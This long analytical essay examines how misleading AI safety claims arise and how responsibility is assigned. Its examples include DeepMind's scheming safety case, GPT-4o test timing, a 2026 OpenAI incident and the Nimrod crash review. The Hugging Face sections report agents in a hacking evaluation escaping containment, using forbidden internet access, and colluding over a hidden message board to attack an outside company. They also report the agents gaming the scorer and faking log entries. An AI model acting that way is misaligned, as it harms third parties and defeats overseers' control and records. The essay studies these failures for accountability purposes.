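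Barrett and five colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the case. DeepMind provided a clarification at the start and could comment on the draft, but otherwise had little input. The reviewers found that the main claim varied within the paper. The text concerns severe harm through scheming by a model in internal use, and the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of it. The top claim in the argument diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which omits "almost certainly" and any mention of scheming or internal use.

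A diagram is the part of a paper people are most likely to copy into a presentation. A director who saw only this diagram, with its wording unchanged, could reasonably think that DeepMind had ruled out all severe harm, including harm from people misusing the model.

The reviewers understood DeepMind to have made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The broader claim needed more evidence than the narrow one, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees, whom companies have historically stopped from doing severe damage unless they were exceptionally skilled at hiding it.

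The reviewers answered with counter-examples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody had needed to hide anything. The reviewers' other main example is a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. This example is weaker because the loss was below their own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

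The reviewers judged that the evidence from the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

Even the word "internal" is ambiguous. DeepMind didn't specify whether it meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services used by billions of people. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card also cites the safety case, although Google released that model to the public. The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had relied on the case when deciding to deploy the model or it was purely research. A reader of the card could easily assume that the safety case covered public use, which DeepMind hadn't claimed.

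DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing a case that the reviewers called unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses compared with most public safety justifications. They could identify the mismatch only because the company had published its argument. Critics have much less to examine when a developer publishes only an assurance.

### Deadlines

Time pressure can make a safety claim misleading without affecting any test result. Two months after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, The Washington Post reported complaints from three anonymous employees that the company had rushed its safety tests to meet the launch date. One of them said OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and had "basically failed at the process", according to Ayag's summary for the news site Rappler.

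OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied this, saying the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. According to the Post, OpenAI had arranged for human evaluators in different cities to be ready to run tests, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

In August 2024, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) released a letter to Altman that cited the Post's report, including a former employee's description of safety work as "rushed and not very solid". The letter asked whether OpenAI had since changed its review process. It also asked for a flowchart showing who could veto a release and an account of every time a product had bypassed the company's safety protocols.

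The employees and the spokesperson could both have been telling the truth. A company can run every test on its list and still leave no time to act on the results. "We completed our safety testing" would then be true, but a reader would infer that a bad result could have delayed the launch. That inference would be false if managers had already fixed the date, and it isn't publicly known whether they had. The employees were anonymous, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o failed a test or that OpenAI misreported a result.

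Retelling can distort accusations as easily as assurances. The employee said that OpenAI had planned a party before it knew whether the model was safe. Ayag paraphrased this as the company throwing the party before testing the model's safety, which would be considerably worse.

### Documents nobody has understood

A company that is short of time may also ask an AI model to write the safety documents. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, whose authors include two of the DeepMind reviewers, warns that such documents can look coherent without reflecting any human understanding. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that its authors understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. Now a language model can draft all the claims, arguments and evidence for M in minutes.

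The executive sincerely believes that M is safe because he trusts the safety team, and the team sincerely believes it because the draft seemed convincing. But none of them could explain why the monitor would catch an unfamiliar trick. The board would naturally infer that qualified people had worked through the argument, and that inference would be false even if the argument happened to be sound.

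The paper proposes that decision-makers claim in writing that they understand enough to make the decision, and then support that claim. They would have to show that they can explain the safety case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and whether it matters. The researchers devised tests of these abilities for RobotCorp, their fictional company, but haven't yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear how well the tests would distinguish people who understand a safety case from people who have rehearsed its conclusions. For M, one useful test would be to ask the executive what he would expect to see if the monitor had stopped working.

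## How a misleading claim is traced to its source

Suppose M leaks confidential code, and the monitor turns out to have been off for ten programmers. The executive remembers someone assuring him that it ran in every session. To trace that assurance, an investigator works back from what the executive heard to the person who first got it wrong, in six steps:

1. Fix the exact words and the date. "The monitor runs in every session" is false if ten programmers had it switched off, but "we require the monitor in every session" may be true.
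2. Find the decision record. It should show which use of M the executive approved and what he had read. Without a record, the investigator has to rebuild the decision from messages and memories, and should say so.
3. Compare the claim with the evidence available on that date. If an engineer discovered the gap in May, the discovery doesn't show that an assurance given in March was careless.
4. Ask the person cited as the authority. If the safety team wrote that "engineering confirmed" the setting, somebody in engineering can say whether they did. Mira Murati took this step when she asked Jason Kwon about the legal opinion that Altman had attributed to his department, and Helen Toner did something similar when she asked for the documents behind three approvals.
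5. Establish who knew what, and when. One person may have known that the monitor was off and another that the programmers were handling secret code, while nobody knew both.
6. Separate the first error from its repetition. If the safety case, the summary and the board paper all copy one engineer's sentence, the investigator has three documents but only one source.

Where possible, investigators should review the documents before interviewing anyone, because people who already know about the leak may misremember what they thought in March. The source may also be an honest error, such as an engineer's trust in a faulty display.

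### The restart before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The incident shows how much an outsider can learn from published accounts alone. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page report on it, and the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

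The decision most worth tracing is the restart of OpenAI's cyber evaluations four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI describes how agents in an earlier run of the same evaluation took control of an internal service that supplies software packages. Staff found the intrusion on 5 July, took the service offline and spent two days on fixes. OpenAI describes the next step in one sentence: "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." Readers can't tell from this who restarted the tests, what assurance that person had received, or whether anybody treated the restart as a decision.

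An outside investigator would therefore stall at the first two steps. The claim that matters is whatever someone inside OpenAI said on 6 or 7 July about whether the tests could safely resume. OpenAI's account of the restart includes neither the wording of any such claim nor a record of the decision. The company's public descriptions of its test environments are easy to find, including a heading in the technical report that the tests "were conducted in a secure environment", but they don't show what was said internally.

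There is much more to go on when it comes to who knew what. The table draws on OpenAI's own chronology.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | Linked suspicious network activity to the hacking tests and to a message board; advised that the run did not need to stop |
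| 5 July | Incident responders | Found that agents had administrator-level control of the package service |
| 5–6 July | Leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents | Were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication signified |
| 7 July | Not identified in the account of the restart | Resumed the tests |
| 20 July | Responders | Connected their agents to the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier |

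Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it more than a week later. Both can be true if the finding never reached those leaders. This gap is the best public lead to the source of any false assurance about the restart, and the next step would be to ask the responders whom they told.

Axios summarised the technical report as showing that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Missing a warning and failing to act on one are different faults, and different people may have been responsible for each. The on-call staff had seen the warning and judged that the run could continue, while the leaders apparently hadn't seen all of it.

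Whether an assurance on 7 July would have been misleading depends on its wording. OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about, and the agents later got out through a previously unknown one. "We have fixed the flaw" could therefore have been true, but "The tests are now contained" would have had much weaker support, because the company had just learned that agents in these tests would attack the systems around them.

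OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. It attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals. It says its report focuses on technical lessons and that it is separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. That review would be a good place to ask who restarted the tests.

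### What the outside investigators could ask

The METR and Redwood investigators were not asked to find out who approved the tests or what safety claim that person relied on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI. The questions cover which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of the test contributed. OpenAI requested the last one. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned fixes.

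OpenAI first planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They couldn't pull data from OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had also closed that model to its own researchers.

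They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. These findings about the agents' conduct could help an investigator judge whether a claim about containment was false, but not identify who made it.

The two reports corroborate each other less than their simultaneous publication might suggest. OpenAI drew partly on the outside investigation for its own report. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. If both reports give the same fact, a reader has to find out whether the investigators established it themselves or OpenAI told them.

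OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the engagement. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where marked in the text. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which could affect what kind of approval the tests needed. The investigators also acknowledge that their concern not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive findings, but investigators who need an invitation have a reason to avoid the questions a company least wants to answer.

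On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that the investigators had analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Another reader agreed that the limits were surprising but pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice. The investigators raise much the same concern about their use of the model. They noticed no lies from it but aren't confident they would have caught any, and they found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Without it, they could not have covered so much material in six days.

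Even the dates of the investigation have to be checked against the full report. Fortune reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026), a summary with the same title as the full report, also gave these as OpenAI's dates. According to the full report, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although virtually all the transcripts the team reviewed came from 7 July or later. Someone who relied on the summary would wrongly infer that OpenAI's dates had excluded the alert of 27 June. It was the choice of questions that kept the staff's response to that alert out of the investigation.

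### Logs that nobody can alter

Tracing a misleading claim depends on accurate records. In July, some of the agents tried to change theirs because they wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They found no agent that had successfully edited a log afterwards, but couldn't rule it out.

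The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI collected it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any way that matters, since they saw only failed attempts and little motive.

Write-once storage, which OpenAI recommended in its September guidelines, would address only part of this problem. It stops anyone from editing or deleting a saved entry, but if an agent fakes an entry, it will preserve the fake. Developers therefore also need to record agents' actions from somewhere the agents can't reach, such as the network equipment their traffic passes through.

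Even a flawless log of the agents' actions would not show why someone restarted the tests. A developer could use the same kind of storage for its approvals. If the decision record for M went into it on 12 March, nobody could change the date or wording after the leak, for example by adding a condition or removing a dissent. The record could still be misleading if the person who wrote it was dishonest.

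### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, could in principle look up an approval while people still remember making it. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent assessors with the same level of access as employees, and Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's terms are not evidence of how far Anthropic has kept its own promise.

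Apollo Research has the most detailed published terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models subvert the training and controls meant to keep them safe. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when employees use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports.

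OpenAI can't request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, but it can request them for the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, according to the terms thezvi quotes. This should make it difficult for OpenAI to suppress a finding without anyone noticing, but readers might still learn that a safeguard failed without seeing the evidence they need to check that claim.

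The rule on conversations with staff matters more for tracing misleading claims. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody approved the restart of a dangerous test. Apollo can't publish this without independent proof or OpenAI's formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

Such a rule is reasonable because an engineer may be repeating gossip or may have missed a meeting. An attestation would also give later investigators the company's exact words to check against other evidence. But a missing approval is unusually hard to prove independently, because it leaves no document. If OpenAI declined to attest, the public would learn that Apollo could not confirm something, but might not learn that it concerned an approval.

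Apollo's choice of witnesses is also limited. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR, whose report the station carried, that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Some of the best evidence about disputed approvals at OpenAI has come from such messages.

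The other three agreements differ in what they would let an investigator find:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documents and a handful of models. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to publish which requests for access OpenAI declined. OpenAI must approve its staff, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
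- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

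In July, Transluce's publication rule would have kept the public from reading its findings about the model behind most of the attack, because that model was internal. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would still have seen them, since it will receive the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. This would give directors a source of information that doesn't depend entirely on managers, making it easier to trace misleading claims inside the company.

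These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR had argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI replied to critics that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models".

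Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say over much of its content or set different terms for each assessor. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Different terms are reasonable for different subjects, but they make it harder to tell whether a gap in one report was the assessor's choice or the company's.

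thezvi points out that no assessor has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for tracing a misleading claim. The closest substitute is a second Transluce assessment, which the two organisations intend to hold in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include information on how test results inform decisions to release models. That might allow an outsider to compare what testers found with what an executive approved.

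### The October dismissals

A month before OpenAI announced these agreements, it fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni said he had also worked on the company's inquiry into the attack.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* presents both sides. Korbak wrote that someone told him orally that OpenAI was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and that he received nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the reason a pretext. Wang said the stated reason for her dismissal was that she had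 accessed an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and later couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI says that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denies firing anyone for raising concerns. In a memo the company released, an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations the three made in a parting letter, which included keeping the promise to embed outside assessors.

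The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published the messages or access records that would show a violation. Thezvi, who is sceptical of the company, acknowledges that it may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to. The three cases may also differ, so OpenAI could be right about one dismissal and wrong about another. For example, an employee can misuse an executive's inbox without speaking to an outside evaluator. METR, which knows what Korbak told its staff, declined to comment.

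Even if OpenAI was right, investigators who rely on staff still have a problem. An outsider often doesn't know which records exist, and needs an employee to explain that a dataset is incomplete or that another team saw the same warning. Some useful information will also be confidential. An employee who doesn't know what the company allows them to disclose may decide it is safest to answer only the question asked.

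Clear rules would help more than general assurances. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The list of approved contacts in Apollo's terms partly does this, since employees on it know they may talk, but it doesn't help someone who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list.

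OpenAI has an internal channel for raising concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith, and requires managers to escalate issues promptly. An employee could use the channel to report that nobody had approved a test. If the company kept the report, it would also have a dated record of who knew about the problem. Whether the law protects an employee who goes outside the company is a separate question.

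### Choosing a tool

No single method covers all six steps. The table compares five methods by what an investigator could learn from each about a decision such as the restart on 7 July.

| Tool | What an investigator can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once logs | What the agents did and when; who started the run, if the logs cover staff | Why that person thought it was safe |
| Incident disclosure deadlines | What the company said by a fixed date | Warnings that nobody classed as an incident |
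| Staff reports | Who objected, what people said aloud, which records to request | Whether the account is accurate, unless documents support it |
| Court discovery | Private messages and sworn answers, even if the company objects | Privileged advice, and matters irrelevant to the case |
| Parliamentary questioning | A named person's public answer to a direct question | Whether the answer is true, unless the committee can obtain records |

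The usefulness of a disclosure deadline depends on which event starts it. OpenAI's November account of how it manages frontier risk included a section on incident response and disclosure. On 21 July the company told the public about the attack, one day after it connected its agents to Hugging Face but 24 days after the first alert. A deadline of a few days would have changed nothing if it started when the company recognised a serious incident, because the on-call staff had decided in June that the run could continue. Starting the deadline at every alert would produce a great many unimportant reports.

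METR has proposed a middle option in which companies systematically log incidents of misbehaviour and outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Outside reviewers could then search the log for warnings that had seemed minor at the time.

Early disclosures will contain mistakes, so it matters how a company corrects them. OpenAI added dated updates to its first statement about Hugging Face. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections preserve what an organisation knew, what changed and why, and so are not a sign of failure. The updates also let an investigator quote the original words.

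Court discovery gives the deepest access to private records, but it is slow. Murati publicly described the disputed exemption two and a half years after the event, and only because Musk's claims made Altman's honesty relevant. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Those are allegations, but if the case proceeds, the state's lawyers may be able to demand the messages OpenAI staff exchanged before the restart and question the people who wrote them.

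Legislators don't have to wait for a lawsuit or limit their questions to its claims. In a 2024 letter to Altman, Senator Warren asked who could veto a release, which is a more direct question than any on METR's agreed list. But a letter from one senator doesn't compel an answer. Even in a formal hearing, a chief executive can truthfully say that he doesn't know who restarted a particular test, and the members will then need a document or another witness to find out.

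## Who answers when many people made the claim

Suppose the investigator has traced the false assurance about M and knows what everyone did. The evaluator's 300 staged attempts were too alike. An engineer switched the monitor off for ten programmers while he fixed a fault, and forgot to switch it back on. The safety team took his word for the settings. A committee member had doubts about the trials but kept them to herself, and the executive approved M after reading a two-page summary. All of them can say, with some justification, that their part was small and that somebody else should have caught the problem.

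When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). The usual responses were to blame whoever was in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging each official by what she had caused and whether she had acted willingly.

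Thompson set out the test in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). People are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions caused it, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance. Who is responsible depends largely on how the outcome is described. For example, nobody caused "the leak" alone, but one engineer left the monitor off. He admits that this approach has a limit, because the damage from a disaster can exceed the total that individuals could fairly answer for.

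The philosophers Braham and van Hees call a case like M's fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. They contrast it with a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a group can be morally responsible for something when none of its members is, which he calls the problem of no hands. An invented vote shows how this might happen. Three committee members consider three premises of the case for M, and each rejects a different one.

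| | The monitor runs in every session | The staged attempts are realistic | Someone will respond to alerts in time | Is the whole case sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chair takes a separate vote on each premise, all three pass by two to one and the committee endorses the case, even though every member voted honestly and thinks the case is unsound.

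Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that conclusions like Pettit's are too quick. In this example there are still people to question, because the chair chose a procedure that could produce this result and any member could have said she thought the case as a whole had failed.

### Four kinds of responsibility

The people involved with M may be arguing past each other, because "responsible" can mean at least four things:

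- **For a task:** the engineer had to keep the monitor running, and he failed to do so whether or not M ever leaked anything.
- **For an outcome:** the engineer helped to cause the leak. If M had never tried to send code out, he would have made the same mistake with nothing worse to answer for.
- **For checking:** the committee had to look for holes in the safety team's work. If it missed one, the safety team is still responsible for leaving it there.
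- **For the design of the process:** somebody set up a system in which one engineer could turn off the monitor without anyone noticing.

Responsibility for design is the kind that organisations most easily neglect, since a process often grows out of many decisions over many years. Thompson therefore wants an organisation that has had a failure to give particular people the job of watching for defects in its structure and correcting them from then on. If they don't do it, everyone will know whom to question after the next failure.

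### The argument for a named individual

The case for holding one person to account for an approval has four premises:

1. Someone had the authority to refuse.
2. That person could have known that the safety claim was unsupported.
3. Relying on other people excuses him only if it was reasonable to rely on them.
4. In this case it was not reasonable.

Therefore he answers for having approved the action on the strength of the claim.

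The fourth premise is easy to leave out, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because an executive who sensibly relied on others has a good excuse. "Answers" here means "takes the blame". He may have to explain himself simply because he had the authority to refuse, and the other premises then help determine whether his explanation is good enough.

The evaluator could not have refused the use of M, so the argument doesn't apply to her and she isn't accountable for the approval. But she controlled her own report. If she described 300 variations on a few tricks as 300 independent trials, she is accountable for that description, because she could have known it was wrong and relied on nobody else for it.

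The committee member who stayed silent could only advise, so she doesn't answer for the approval either. But she had noticed the weakness in the trials, and her only excuse is that she expected a colleague to raise it. That would be reasonable if she had heard someone else express the same doubt. Otherwise she answers for giving incomplete advice. Her silence also strengthens the executive's defence, since he received a recommendation with no dissent.

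The executive did have the authority. Suppose the company's lawyer had told him that M didn't need to go to the committee. He could reasonably rely on this if he had given the lawyer the facts and received a definite answer. That advice would excuse him for skipping the committee, but he would still answer for approving M without evidence that the monitor worked. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, it is not settled whether Altman had received the legal opinion he reportedly described.

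An executive may also argue that he couldn't have known what one engineer would do. Thompson mostly rejects this excuse, because some kinds of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions, even if he can't foresee the specific lapse. Switching off an inconvenient safeguard is surely one of these faults.

Relying on an adviser is also less reasonable when the adviser would lose money by objecting. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. According to Thompson, rating these securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse, and an agency that refused a good rating would soon lose the client.

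The misinformed director has the best defence. She could have reversed the decision, but if managers told her that the monitor covered everyone and nothing suggested otherwise, only an audit would have revealed the truth. Directors can't audit everything, so she doesn't answer for the approval. She loses this defence once she learns something inconsistent with what they told her. She then needs to ask for the documents, as Helen Toner did at OpenAI.

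### The Nimrod safety case

A British military accident provides a real case for testing the argument. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to assess "where responsibility lies for any failures" and what lessons to learn, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009.

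Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to fuel that probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot air duct. The duct had been a hazard for decades, and a safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005 was the best chance to find it. Preparing it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

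BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, did the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the job, and "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards remained.

The customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the group at the Ministry of Defence that kept the aircraft flying. It accepted the work and later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to give independent advice but signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

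| Organisation | Main failing, according to Haddon-Cave | People he criticised |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Rushed the work and hid how much was unfinished | Chief airworthiness engineer, task leader, flight systems and avionics manager |
| Nimrod project team | Left the project to a relatively junior person; did not read the reports carefully; misjudged the fire risk | Team leader, head of air vehicle, safety manager |
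| QinetiQ | Supported sign-off without checking the work | Task manager, technical assurance manager |
| Defence Logistics Organisation, the ministry's support arm | Let cuts and reorganisation displace safety | Two successive chiefs |

Haddon-Cave blamed the project team even though BAE Systems had misled it, because the team had the reports and could have found the open hazards by reading them. A person who misleads and a person who fails to check can both be responsible, and blaming one doesn't have to reduce the other's blame.

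QinetiQ's signature did more harm than having no adviser would have, because it made the sign-off look safer than it was. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a given hazard one time in ten. If they work independently, all three will miss it only one time in 1,000. If two of them sign because the first did, the hazard gets through one time in ten, and the file still shows three signatures.

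The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption had turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. He still criticised individuals when he judged that they had fallen below the standards that "might reasonably have been expected of them at the time", given their rank and role (quoted in SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*). He also had to consider naming them necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest.

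### The pressure on the project team

George Baber, who led the Nimrod team, had a strong claim to sympathy. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the chapter of the Review on the ministry's organisation, describes how his superiors expected him to save money, reorganise, support wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and keep the aircraft flying past its planned retirement. The letter that gave him his authority in November 2003 had 31 paragraphs, and airworthiness came in the last one. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained Baber's failures, but did not accept them as an excuse.

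Baber told the Review that he had at times lacked supervision and had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of safety authority above him. Haddon-Cave thought this complaint had considerable merit. But the ministry removed that tier on 1 April 2005, after the team had completed the safety case. The change could have weakened oversight in the 17 months before the crash, but it can't explain why Baber's team had accepted BAE Systems' work.

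Haddon-Cave declined to blame Baber's supervisors. The director general who had delegated safety authority to Baber was responsible for about 25 project teams and couldn't realistically supervise each one. Baber's immediate managers until 2005 were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, none of them an engineer. Auditors had praised the team's safety management, and Baber was capable and well regarded. In June 2003 he signed a progress report stating that QinetiQ "has been appointed as the Independent Safety Assessor", although Haddon-Cave found that the team had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser. Anyone who relied on that report had little reason to suspect a problem.

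This is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same chapter, where Haddon-Cave wrote that "Delegation is not abrogation" and that anyone who delegates safety authority has a personal duty to make sure the recipient is using it properly. If a supervisor can escape that duty by having too many teams to supervise, an organisation could excuse all its supervisors by overloading them. He wrote that the ministry had "orphaned" risk, "with everyone involved but no-one responsible".

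Haddon-Cave looked to more senior officers. General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger ran the Defence Logistics Organisation in turn from 1999 to 2004. He criticised them for presiding over the cuts and constant reorganisation, not for the sign-off itself. In Thompson's terms, they answered for the design of the process. AI companies could likewise face the question of whether to hold responsible whoever sets a launch date and leaves an overworked safety team to meet it.

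### What those criticised replied

In their first responses, BAE Systems said that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ said it wanted time to digest the report and would seek to learn from it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

BAE Systems' objection to the evidence had some merit, since most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it. If the cause is uncertain, so is Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a proper safety case would have prevented the loss. But two outside agencies had confirmed the main findings of the RAF's original inquiry, and doubt about the fire doesn't change what the company told its customer in 2004. Haddon-Cave said BAE Systems had been "in denial" throughout his review, according to an archived news report on News Sniffer.

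Baber had already given evidence at the inquest. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he acknowledged a mistake in the hazard assessment and said they would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew now. This is an objection to the second premise, that he could have known. It is a good defence against the charge that he knowingly accepted a deadly risk, but a much weaker one against the charge that his team didn't read the reports carefully, because ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who had the information.

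### The case against naming people

Haddon-Cave himself later said that the deeper causes of the accident were organisational and managerial, and in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) he called it "an accident waiting to happen". If he was right about the causes, replacing ten people would not have made the next aircraft much safer, and publishing their names might have encouraged everyone else to think that removing them had solved the problem.

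It is also difficult to choose fairly whom to name. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, a website critical of the Review, objects that Haddon-Cave criticised Cowan over savings of 20% in four years but praised Michael Alcock, the RAF's chief engineer from 1991 to 1996. The site claims that the direct airworthiness budget was cut by 28% three times in a row while Alcock was in post, which would be a total fall of more than 60%. The terms of reference reproduced in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* go back to 1979, so Haddon-Cave could have looked at those years. The objection doesn't clear Cowan, but it shows how a list of culprits can mislead by leaving people out.

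Holding only the organisation responsible avoids this problem, and an organisation is usually better able than its staff to pay compensation and make reforms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the main worry as whether one can blame a group without being unjust to members who did no harm. Thompson argues that this approach doesn't really escape individual responsibility, because individual members still bear many of the consequences. Blaming the organisation alone also treats the engineer who left the monitor off and a colleague who had never heard of M as equally guilty or equally innocent.

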